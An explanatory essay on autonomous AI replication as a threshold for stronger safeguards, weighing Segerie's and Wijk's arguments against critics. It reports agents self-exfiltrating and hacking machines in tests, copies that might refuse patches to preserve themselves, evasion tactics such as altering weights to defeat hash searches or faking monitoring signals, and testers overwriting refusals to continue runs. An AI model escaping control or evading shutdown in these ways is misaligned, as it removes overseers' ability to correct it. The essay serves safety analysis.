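# Autonomous Replication as the Point Where Deployment Safeguards Stop Applying

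## Deployment safeguards and autonomous replication explained

Autonomous replication is when an AI system sets up working copies of itself on new machines and keeps them running without human help. Developers limit the harm their systems can do partly by controlling the servers they run on. Some in AI safety argue that a system able to replicate could escape that control, so stronger precautions should be in place before any system gains the ability. The premise, as Grey and Segerie (2025) state it in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, is that once an AI system replicates reliably, measures such as monitoring the requests it receives or shutting down servers stop working.

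### Weights, scaffolds and hosted models

A present-day AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Its neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives useful outputs, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting files cost very little to copy by comparison, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model.

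Weights do nothing by themselves, however. A language model takes in text and produces text, so if it writes "rent a server", another program, called the scaffold, has to rent it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple one. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the kinds of action available. The model writes out reasoning if needed, then names its next action. The scaffold carries out the action on a virtual machine, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back for the next step. The model and scaffold together make up an AI agent.

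In those experiments, the scaffold reached GPT-4 and Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, while the weights remained with OpenAI and Anthropic. A model used this way is called a hosted model. If an agent built on a hosted model copied its scaffold to a hundred rented computers, all hundred copies would still send their requests to one provider, who could refuse them. A copy is independent of the developer only if it includes the weights and runs on hardware that the developer does not control.

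Developers choose how much access to give to a model. Some keep it entirely private, while others offer it through an app or an API, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) without handing over the model's weights. In all these cases the developer keeps custody of the weights, meaning control over the files and the machines they run on. Developers of open-weight models choose to give up custody by letting anyone download the weights.

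### What a developer can do while it runs the model

Deployment safeguards are the measures a developer applies to a model in use. The main ones differ in what they act on.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests and to resist attempts to trick it | The weights |
| Filters | Block or alter harmful material on its way into or out of the model | Traffic through the provider's servers |
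| Monitoring | Watches requests, outputs, written reasoning or internal computation for signs of misuse or misbehaviour | Activity on the provider's servers |
| Usage policies | Set out what customers may and may not do with the model | The customer's terms of service |
| Account bans | End service for a customer who breaks the rules | The customer's access |
| Rollback | Withdraws a faulty version and restores an earlier one | The version on the provider's servers |
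| Patching | Corrects a flaw that came to light after release | The hosted model or the software around it |

Two more measures apply when the model works as an agent. Sandboxing limits what the agent can access, for instance by denying it an internet connection or permission to edit files. A human overseer may review actions before the scaffold executes them, as in many of Kinniment and colleagues' tests.

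None of these safeguards is dependable alone. Developers train a model to refuse by constructing attacks and teaching it to withstand them, but they cannot train against an attack until they have examples of it, and attackers keep finding new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one initiative that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers report that attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads now succeed less often, though the success rate remains relatively high. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and rely on finding and fixing failures after release. A provider can fix a hosted model for all users at once, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

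### What counts as autonomous replication

The most widely used definition comes from the same 2023 paper, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published soon after changing its name from ARC Evals. Its subject is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. According to Kinniment and colleagues, an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

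- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it has to trade, into additional computing power;
- set up its weights and scaffold on further machines, and improve on its own design;
- notice that an approach is not working and switch to a different one.

The abilities form a loop in which earnings pay for computers, the computers run copies, and the copies can earn more money. A system that could install itself but had no income would stop when the hosting bill came due, unless it found computing power it did not have to pay for. The definition includes the ability to change strategy because a cloud company may close an account, a payment may fail, or a website may require proof of identity. The phrase "to the extent that" makes ARA a matter of degree, since a system may be good at renting servers but very bad at earning the money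 to pay for them.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately leave stealing one's own weights off the list, even though a system needs its weights to install itself elsewhere. They want a threshold that bounds the risk from a model even when its weights have already leaked or been stolen. The system may then have ready access to its weights, and malicious holders can fine-tune it towards the limits of its capabilities.

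Suppose a model has all four abilities but cannot get past its developer's security. A definition that required the model to steal its own files would place it below the threshold only because of that security. If an employee then leaked the files, the model would have everything it needed to spread, even though its abilities had not changed.

Other researchers define autonomous replication differently. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI evaluation body, divides it into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, which includes stealing them; replicating onto new computers; obtaining resources; and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and avoiding a return to human control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a much narrower notion, self-replication, in which an agent deploys a complete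 working replica of itself, including its weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. This definition does not require the agent to earn anything.

An agent can meet one of these definitions and fail another. An agent that copies itself around a cluster its owner pays for satisfies the narrow definition, though it may be far from capable of ARA. An agent with every ARA ability could still fail the Institute's weight-theft tasks. A headline that an AI system "can self-replicate" therefore means little unless readers know which definition the testers used.

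### Capability and escape

A system has replication capability if it could replicate autonomously, whether or not it ever has. Escape is the moment a copy starts running outside its developer's control. A highly capable system may never leave its guarded server, while a weak one may escape because a person takes the files and runs them at home.

Tests of replication capability deliberately set aside whether the system would choose to replicate. GPT-4 and Claude, trained to refuse unethical requests, often declined parts of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set them. The human overseers then rewrote the refusal, turning "I cannot complete this task" into a statement that the agent would make a plan, and let the run continue. In one phishing exercise this happened ten times, in roughly 6% of the agent's actions. The researchers wanted to know what the agents were able to do, and also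 to get some idea of what a model might do if somebody had trained the refusals out of it. (Even so, these agents managed only the easiest of the twelve tasks.)

A model can be outside its developer's control but still under someone else's, as when a person downloads it and runs it on a private computer. METR reserves the term rogue AI for an agent that no person or organisation controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what it calls rogue replication, in which one agent or a small group copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, until it becomes a self-sustaining population that continues past its original task without anyone's authority. How long such a population lasted would depend on how quickly it produced new copies and on the removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders shut down in a given period.

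The ability to replicate also matters for deliberate misuse. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent that replicates on its own initiative from one that people release to replicate, as criminals have long released computer worms. The technical ability might be the same in both cases, but in the second a human has already supplied the weights, the first computer and the motive.

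### Four ways for weights to leave

Weights can come to run outside the developer's control by publication, theft, leak or exfiltration by the model.

Publication is the ordinary route. It is lawful and often beneficial, since it lets researchers and smaller companies study and adapt models they could never afford to train. It is also permanent, because although hosting sites can deter casual users by taking a model down, anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for this reason, and because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

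Theft means an outsider or insider takes weights the developer meant to keep. The most capable models are attractive targets for anyone from amateur hackers to states. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is limited reassurance because a competent thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

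In a leak, unlike a theft, somebody with access to the files lets them out, carelessly or on purpose. In a well-known example, Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 under a non-commercial licence to researchers approved case by case, and within about a week copies were circulating on a public file-sharing network.

Exfiltration means moving weights off the developer's machines without permission, whether a human thief or the model itself does it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that agents have attempted self-exfiltration in controlled evaluations. Self-exfiltration is the only one of the four routes that needs no human accomplice, so it is the most likely to leave a copy that no human controls from the start. After publication, theft or a leak, somebody has to choose to run the model, and that person may well want to keep control of it.

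### What a capability threshold is for

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have certain precautions in place. It is usually written as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. Several large developers have published such commitments in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks.

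Precautions have to be in place before a model gains a dangerous ability, because by the time the developer discovers the ability, it may be too late to respond. A developer can add a filter to a hosted model or withdraw it, but can do neither once the weights are public. The AI Security Institute expects the harms of autonomous replication to be especially hard to reverse, and likewise calls for better safeguards and early warning before the capability fully emerges. Whether replication is that hard to reverse is one of the main points in dispute.

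Tests also lag behind what a model can do. Kinniment and colleagues stress that they measured particular agents, not the limits of the underlying models, because further training, a better scaffold or more convenient tools could turn the same weights into a more capable agent. They also did not think their results gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers ran tests partway through training. Tests therefore need a safety margin. Their twelve tasks were easier than ARA itself, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from the threshold. Similarly, failing the Institute's component tests suggests that a model cannot replicate, although passing all of them would not prove that it can.

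Developers have applied the same caution to other dangers. In 2025 several of them put heightened safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Their frameworks treat replication less consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic tracked it in past versions as a capability requiring safeguards, but the 2025 versions summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have no separate category for it among their covered risks. Magic, a smaller developer, does list ARA, and Microsoft lists "advanced autonomy".

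A company that only deploys agents built on another developer's model has fewer options. It can cap the number of agents, their resource use and their total spending, and it can choose models that fall below the threshold. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats finding that threshold as a job mainly for frontier laboratories and safety researchers.

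## The case for replication as the threshold

A developer could make any of several dangerous abilities the trigger for its strongest precautions, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Grey and Segerie argue that replication is different because it would let an AI system operate outside human oversight altogether, whereas other dangerous capabilities amplify risks that already exist. If a hosted model proves too helpful to people planning poisonings, its developer can restrict it the same day. But if that model has spent the past month copying itself onto rented servers, the developer can restrict only the version it still runs.

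### The argument in premises

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every deployment safeguard works through something the developer controls, such as its servers, its customers' accounts or the choice of which version of the model to run.
2. An independent copy, with its own weights and on hardware that the developer does not control, can run without any of those things.
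3. If the copy can also sustain itself, it does not lapse when the starting money runs out or when the person who launched it gives up.
4. A developer cannot count on keeping the weights in its custody for ever, and nobody can count on removing every self-sustaining copy once some exist.
5. Therefore, stronger precautions must be in place before a model becomes able to replicate and sustain itself.

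A self-replicating copy differs from a file on somebody's laptop because it can sustain itself. A hobbyist who runs downloaded weights at home also has an independent copy, but it stops when he switches off the computer, and a court can order him to do so. A copy that pays its own hosting bills has no such operator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a growing population of agents, spread across many places, with no single off switch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes the difficulty of shutting the copies down to a lack of authority, since they could occupy machines belonging to many organisations and no party could enforce a shutdown across all of them.

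The conclusion depends on both halves of the fourth premise. A model's ability to replicate would do no harm outside the developer's systems if the developer could guard the weights perfectly, and developers could wait for an escape before acting if defenders could reliably remove every copy. Critics mostly attack the claim that defenders cannot reliably remove every copy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, offers that claim some support. It argues that even if a dangerous model's weights had reached only a small group, authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, and concludes only that a system capable of autonomous replication "could be difficult to contain".

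The conclusion concerns what a model can do, even though most of the premises concern copies that have already escaped, because testers can measure a model's abilities before release. Nobody can observe an escape until it has happened, and perhaps not for some time afterwards. Abilities also change quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a model well short of the threshold might have a successor that crosses it before the developer has finished strengthening its security. On an earlier version of its website, METR likewise rejected waiting to see whether dangers appeared. It added that when an AI system brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it cannot lie only with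 the company that creates it.

### What remains of each safeguard

The first two premises are general claims about safeguards, so testing them requires checking each safeguard against a copy that is independent of the original. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, sought this independence in experiments at Fudan University by mainly choosing models whose weights they could run locally and by requiring that a replica survive without the original. The table below assumes a copy that meets both conditions.

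| Safeguard | What it relies on | What remains of it for an independent copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Weights that nobody has altered | All of it at first, because the copy has the same weights; little or nothing if somebody trains the refusals away |
| Filters | Traffic that passes through the provider's servers | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy installs filters |
| Monitoring | The provider's access to requests, outputs and logs | Nothing for the developer, though a hosting company might notice unusual activity |
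| Usage policies | A customer who has accepted the terms and has something to lose | Perhaps a legal claim against a human operator; nothing if the copy has no operator |
| Account bans | The customer's need for the provider's service | Nothing for the developer, though other companies can close accounts that the copy uses |
| Rollback | The provider's choice of which version to run | Nothing; the faulty version keeps running |
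| Patching | The provider's control of the hosted model and its software | An offer of a corrected version, which reaches only copies that accept it |
| Sandboxing | Control of the machine and its network connection | Nothing, since the copy runs on another machine |
| Human approval of actions | A scaffold that waits for a person's consent | Nothing if the copy uses a scaffold without that step |
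| Caps on spending and on the number of agents | An organisation that pays the bills and starts the agents | Nothing once the copies pay their own way |

Refusal training is the clear exception to the first premise. A model that refuses to write ransomware on its developer's servers will also refuse on a rented machine in another country, at least at first. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away, and may not need to. In the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, overseers replaced the model's refusals with stock sentences that contained no information about the task, and this was usually enough to stop further refusals. Anyone who controls an independent copy's scaffold can automate the same kind of edit. Newer models may be less susceptible to such edits, but nobody would be monitoring for attempts.

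The refusals also stop improving. A provider keeps training its hosted model against newly discovered attacks, while an independent copy keeps the defences it had when it left. So the first premise should change slightly, to say that each safeguard either works through something the developer controls or is in the weights, where the developer can no longer maintain it. The revised premise still supports the argument, as long as refusals remain easy to remove. If developers learned to train models so thoroughly that neither editing nor further training could remove their good behaviour, independent copies would be much less worrying, however many there were.

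Replicated copies might also go unpatched. People who run ordinary software usually have reasons to install security updates, and their computers often do it automatically. But a serious correction to an AI model usually means new weights, so a copy that installed one would be replacing itself with a different version. A copy that had learned to preserve itself might not accept the patch, and a person running a copy might refuse it too, particularly if it removed something they found useful.

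The table covers only the developer's powers. The first two premises establish only that the developer's methods for limiting harm mostly stop working. Cloud companies, banks and police would keep their powers, and the premises don't show how effective those would be against escaped copies.

### A dangerous fault, four weeks after release

To illustrate this loss, suppose a developer releases a model on 1 February. On 1 March, a researcher reports that a series of innocent-looking questions leads the model to write a workable plan for contaminating a city's water supply.

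If the model is hosted, the developer can block those questions with a filter by the afternoon. It can search its logs for accounts that asked them, ban those accounts and tell the police. It can also replace the model with the previous version while it trains a correction, which reaches all customers at once. None of this undoes the first four weeks, and anybody who saved the plan still has it. But the developer knows roughly how long the exposure lasted and has a list of people who may have taken advantage of it.

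Suppose a single self-sustaining copy got out on the day of release, and the number of copies doubled every week. By 1 March there are sixteen. The developer takes the same steps as before, which protect its own customers but have no effect on the copies. The developer does not know where the copies are and has no record of what anybody has asked them. It can publish a corrected version, but a copy with no operator will install that version only if something in the copy's scaffold or training leads it to. The developer can also warn hosting companies about the fault, but other people might learn how to exploit the fault from a warning detailed enough to be useful.

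If defenders then find fifteen of the copies and shut them down, the remaining copy becomes sixteen again within four weeks at the same rate of growth. The defenders would have to find copies at least as fast as new ones appeared, and would need a way to know when they had found the last one.

The fault might instead be in how the model behaves, such as a tendency to deceive people who try to correct it. The developer can withdraw a hosted model regardless of its behavior, but the fault itself would affect whether independent copies accepted the correction.

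The second half of the example makes large assumptions. A copy that could not earn enough to pay for its computing would soon stop running, and sixteen copies that were noticed quickly might do little damage. Critics of the replication threshold also emphasize that some of the problems would arise if the developer had published the weights.

### Why the risk becomes hard to bound

Developers usually try to show that the harm from a model cannot exceed some level by testing what it can do with a given amount of time, money and computing power, then limiting how people use it. Kinniment and colleagues argue that replication undermines this reasoning. If a system can spread large numbers of copies of itself outside human control, a risk assessment has to allow for what thousands or millions of them might accomplish over years of running time.

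The change in scale matters because tests can easily miss rare successes. Kinniment and colleagues' study had 48 runs. Suppose an agent could break into a certain kind of company network once in every 10,000 attempts. In 48 attempts, it would have about a 0.5% chance of succeeding even once, so testers would almost certainly report that it could not break in. A thousand copies, each trying once a day, would make 365,000 attempts in a year and succeed about 36 times on average.

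That calculation treats every attempt as independent, which makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if a task needs knowledge that the model lacks, a million copies may all fail in the same way. Kinniment and colleagues respond that the copies could change. They could spend what they earn on running faster, fine-tuning themselves or writing better scaffolds, and possibly on training more advanced successors. They might improve specifically at something that could cause a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons. A test of the original model would then be a poor guide to what the copies could do a few years later.

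Copies could cause some harms without becoming more capable. Kinniment and colleagues mention ransomware, blackmail, manipulation, and paying people to commit crimes. Human criminals already do these things, but each scam takes somebody's time. A large population of copies could run many such schemes at once, so an ability that is only a nuisance in one agent could do serious damage in a hundred thousand. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it depends only on the number of copies.

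Risk assessors could no longer assume that someone would stop the system after a certain amount of use, whether criminals launched the copies or a badly trained system spread by itself.

A risk that cannot be bounded is not necessarily large, however. *The Closing Window* points out that some systems capable of ARA might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. Its strongest warning is about a system that is both capable of ARA and catastrophically dangerous, because shutting that system down could prove extraordinarily difficult. METR's early statement raised a similar concern, that it is difficult to put an upper limit on the damage if dangerous systems can also replicate and resist shutdown. On this view, the ability to replicate multiplies a model's other dangers. A model with few of them might replicate for years and be little more than a costly nuisance, though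 its developer would have to be very confident that it could not learn more harmful behavior in that time.

### Segerie's point of no return

Segerie (2024) makes a stronger claim in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, arguing that the world has passed a point of no return once a system capable of ARA "with full adaptation" is running in the wild.

Segerie's argument starts with the price of hardware. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to rent a graphics processor, the type of chip that usually runs AI models. If a copy of a model can earn $1 an hour continuously and without help, it can pay for itself, and he expects something like exponential growth to follow. (A copy that earns exactly $1 an hour only survives. At $1.10 an hour, it would take ten hours to save enough for one hour on a second processor.) Segerie thinks the number of copies would probably level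 off at some point, but he does not find this very comforting, because a stable population could still resemble an endemic virus, one that circulates permanently and is hard to get rid of.

The point of no return would come when somebody published or leaked a model that could earn enough to survive and reproduce, and could adapt to avoid detection and shutdown. Segerie gives several reasons why it would then probably be too late to stop it. People could easily think of building such an agent. The original weights would already be on file-sharing networks, and nobody could delete them from there. Shutting down the internet would stop the logistics that supply cities with food. Restarting every server at the large cloud companies would not be enough, because the model could spread again from a single copy lying dormant on a local computer, or someone could download it and relaunch it.

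By full adaptation he means, among other things, that the system can hide successfully. In one of his examples, defenders could search for files with the same SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, as the escaped weights. If a copy fine-tuned itself even slightly, its fingerprint would change and the search would miss it. Defenders would then need a more sophisticated method, such as looking for similar weights or recognising how the copies behaved.

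Segerie estimates a 60% chance that a system that reached this stage would trigger an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control. He expects selection among the copies to favour those that preserve themselves and, eventually, those that seek more power. He thinks humans would lose control long before anybody died. He does not necessarily expect the first systems capable of ARA to kill people, but he worries much more about the generation after them.

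He makes an exception for early systems with incomplete adaptation. These would probably be "very dumb", and society might stop them if they caused enough disruption. He is unsure how strong or competent the response would be, and mentions Covid as a reason for doubt. These systems might also be useful on the whole, for example as capable assistants, which would encourage companies to keep going. If so, people would have the least reason to act while they still could. His main uncertainty is whether convincing warning shots would come before the point of no return.

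Some of Segerie's reasons are stronger than others. Nobody can reliably delete a popular file from the internet, but weights do nothing unless they are run, so even if the files last, running copies may not. Defenders also have many options short of turning off the internet, though how well those would work is a separate question. The 60% figure is Segerie's personal judgement and isn't based on a model or data. It also assumes that a fully adaptive system already exists, so it isn't an estimate of how likely one is. In May 2024, he guessed that between six months and five years remained.

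Segerie still wants people who work on AI safety to make a non-proliferation treaty one of their first proposals, and he thinks that tests by the largest companies miss a serious danger from openly released models. One reply to his post objected that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a convenient benchmark, and that others had since mistaken it for a threat in its own right. Whether ARA is used as a benchmark or a danger threshold, testers need to know when a model has met it.

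### Wijk's concrete threshold

Kinniment and colleagues treat ARA as a matter of degree. This is a sensible description, but it gives developers no specific point at which to act. Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of their study who does threat modelling at METR, tried to define one soon afterwards. He offered it as a rough personal attempt and asked for criticism, including on whether the bar was too low or too high.

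Wijk imagines a system in an unmonitored data centre. It has a virtual machine, internet access, its own weights and scaffold code, and some money. It meets the threshold if it can fund and create replicas without human help and become plausibly resilient to human opposition. Beyond the usual ARA abilities, Wijk requires that each replica end up with roughly the resources the original started with. Without that condition, each generation could have fewer resources than the last, and the copying would soon stop.

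No laboratory can safely find out whether an agent would evade the police or build up a billion-dollar criminal business. Wijk therefore makes four assumptions in the agent's favour:

- An agent that can go from one copy to a few could go on to make many.
- Its resistance to shutdown has to be plausible, not proven.
- It has to cope only with moderate changes in the world.
- Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, testers assume that circumstances favour the agent.

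Moderate changes are roughly those that might happen in a year, or that would cost society well under $1 billion. A website might close, an email provider might adjust its spam filter, or a few banks might tighten their identity checks. The agent would not have to survive a requirement for biometric proof that a human was behind every online action.

To count an agent as resilient, Wijk requires that it can hide its traces well enough that nobody could easily tell where it was running, or that it can obtain computing power in several unrelated ways, for example by renting from companies in different countries and breaking into poorly managed data centres. Copies that differed from one another and kept no record of their successors would be harder to track down, since finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. Wijk is not confident that either ability would be enough, and says he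 is being extremely conservative.

He then sketches tasks that could stand in for the full threshold. Nearly any system capable of ARA should be able to open an email account, install a small language model on a rented server and fix a simple bug in its own web browser, though passing these tasks would prove little. Harder, borderline tasks include building a $2,000 website for a client, stealing a simulated student's password, and setting up a server that nobody could trace to the agent's existing accounts. Some systems might manage ARA without passing all of these. Other tasks, such as founding a company and raising at least $1 million without revealing that the founder is an AI, would suggest that a system was well past the threshold.

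Under his proposed rule, a developer would specify a more detailed set of tasks about as difficult as the borderline group, and make sure that nobody could use its models to build an agent that passed more than some fraction of them, such as half. An outsider could check this, which is a considerable advantage over a general promise to be careful. But a model could cross the line even if its copies would not survive for long. Someone who accepts the fourth premise will think that reasonable, because a false alarm causes a delay, while missing a real danger might be impossible to correct. Those who expect defenders to remove copies easily will think the rule restricts useful agents too much, since customers want agents that can build websites and manage servers.

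### Replication in international statements

Concern about machines that copy themselves predates current language models. Pan and colleagues trace it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could replicate itself. They also cite the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles as an early warning about AI systems that replicate and improve themselves. In 2024, two international statements made AI replication a matter for governments.

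The first came in March from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and take part. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. The other red lines concern power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal at the meeting to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

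The IDAIS statement's red line on replication forbids AI systems from being *able* to copy themselves unaided, whether or not they ever do it, while its red line on power-seeking forbids certain actions. The statement therefore implies that no model with this ability should exist, which goes further than the stronger precautions supported by the premises above. The replication red line also sets a lower bar than Wijk's in one respect, because it does not require a system to earn money or withstand opposition. On a literal reading, an agent that could copy itself between two computers in the same office would cross it.

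IDAIS asked governments to require registration for AI models and training runs above certain sizes, and to make access to global markets conditional on meeting common standards. Developers would have to show convincingly, through thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the red lines. Tests would have to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line, which is essentially the argument's conclusion. In a later statement from Venice, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the group specified that developers should demonstrate this to their own countries' authorities.

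The second statement carried more political weight but committed its signatories to less. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that May. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human permission as one way this might happen. Propensity covers what a model tends to do, which the IDAIS line on replication does not address.

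The ministers agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the levels at which risks would be severe without suitable precautions, but they did not set a replication threshold. They hoped to have proposals ready to consider before the next summit, in France, and noted that they needed more empirical data on highly autonomous systems. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. MLex (2024) reported that China's representatives attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

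## The case that replication is neither irreversible nor decisive

Critics of the replication threshold first object that replication is not irreversible, because other people still control everything an escaped copy needs. A copy on a rented server is beyond its developer's reach, but one company owns the server, another supplies the electricity, a bank or cryptocurrency exchange handles the payments, and a network operator carries the traffic. These parties' controls, they argue, take the place of the developer's safeguards, and any of them can still cut the copy off.

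Their second objection is that replication is not decisive. Copying a model gives it no new skills, and the copies would exist alongside developers and governments that have better models and far more hardware.

Either objection could be correct without the other. Escaped copies might circulate for decades and do no more damage than email spam. Or they might be very dangerous, but cloud companies and police might remove them all within a month.

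### Stopping copies from buying computing power

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised both objections in a reply to Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He expected rogue agents to live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to detect them and shut them down. If they grew large enough to spend serious amounts of money, they would also have to fool the police and withstand public scrutiny. He later added that the more labour the copies have, the easier they are to detect. He thought it would be hard to stop the crimes they might commit for money, but relatively easy to stop them paying for computing power.

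This asymmetry makes some sense, because a fraudster can choose from billions of potential victims, whereas a copy of a large model needs specialised processors, which come from far fewer sellers. Governments could require those sellers to check who their customers are, as banks already do under "know your customer" rules.

Others in the discussion doubted that it would be so easy. One pointed out that there are many untracked processors, in gaming computers as well as data centres, and that many companies rent or sell them with hardly any identity checks. Another had rented three machines the week before, each with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, without any check, though the largest models might need more machines than that. If sellers became stricter, agents might recruit people to buy processors in shops, receive deliveries through intermediaries, or find someone to set up a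 fake AI start-up. They could house the hardware with data-centre operators who ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings. An operation divided into dozens or hundreds of separate cells might survive the loss of several, as insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived determined attempts to destroy them.

The commenter who set out these possibilities also conceded that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most processors, and that the agents' position would worsen over time as manufacturers and governments handled newer processors more carefully. The commenter claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to eliminate completely, even with a concerted global effort.

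This leaves less disagreement than first appears. Suppose that 95 of 100 hosting companies refuse every customer they cannot identify. A copy that tries them one after another will still find a host among the other five. But if the companies are of similar size, the copies can use at most a twentieth of the hardware. Segerie's point of no return requires only that something survives, while Ngo is mostly talking about how large the population could get. Identity checks could therefore leave a small rogue population that is never fully eliminated, and how much that matters depends on what the survivors could do later.

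### How visible a large model would be

Copies might avoid paying for hardware by breaking into other people's computers. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that agents had done this in a test network. Several security specialists responded that it would be much harder on real networks.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses), told *The Guardian* that many such test environments are "like soft jelly", as Futurism reports. The researchers had planted the vulnerabilities, and he thought the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even medium monitoring. He also said that making each copy would mean sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine, which for a skilled attacker would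 be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain".

A traditional computer worm may be smaller than a photograph, but the model files in the Palisade study came to about 119 gigabytes, according to Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an AI adoption specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 16 minutes, even if nothing else uses the line. An agent could make the transfer less conspicuous by slowing it to a hundredth of that speed, but each new machine would then take more than a day, giving defenders that long to notice.

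O'Reilly's argument is good against an agent that spreads through a well-run company, but it is weaker elsewhere. Few households watch their network traffic, and some companies do not watch theirs closely. A cloud company expects its customers to download large files, including AI models, so a copy that rented a server openly would not stand out in this way. The argument also weakens as models of a given ability become smaller.

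However, the models that could most easily spread unnoticed are also the least dangerous. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly self-replicate at present because it needs so many resources. Smaller models can run on a machine with a decent graphics card, but they are less capable, so they should be worse at breaking into systems and hiding.

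A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why autonomous replicating agents are probably not an ...*, applies a similar argument to data centres. Hardware that can run the most advanced models is valuable, so its owners have strong reasons to look after it. If an agent openly took over a data centre, the owners could turn everything off, reset it and start again. An agent that took only 1% of the capacity and faked the monitoring signals might last longer, but it would have to stay small to remain hidden. The post forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models.

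That forecast depends on owners being competent, and the post's author admits that they have not always been. The author describes much of the hardware used to train frontier models in early 2026 as negligently set up, and blames this for the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, but thinks such faults are not fundamentally hard to fix. One commenter who works in cybersecurity was much less optimistic about other companies. Allowing for the fact that customers often call for help during an attack, the commenter estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled group for more than a few weeks. In the commenter's experience, few companies run even the simple, standalone checks that would reveal their worst weaknesses, let alone use AI to find them.

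### Controls that nobody coordinates

Defenders of the threshold can accept that every copy depends on somebody else's machine and still argue that this doesn't make up for the developer losing the ability to stop the model with a single decision. Hundreds of companies might instead have to recognise the problem, find the copies among their own customers and act at roughly the same time. The Palisade researchers make a similar point, reported by Euronews in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if the agent had already made working copies elsewhere. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, goes further, and told *The Guardian* that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

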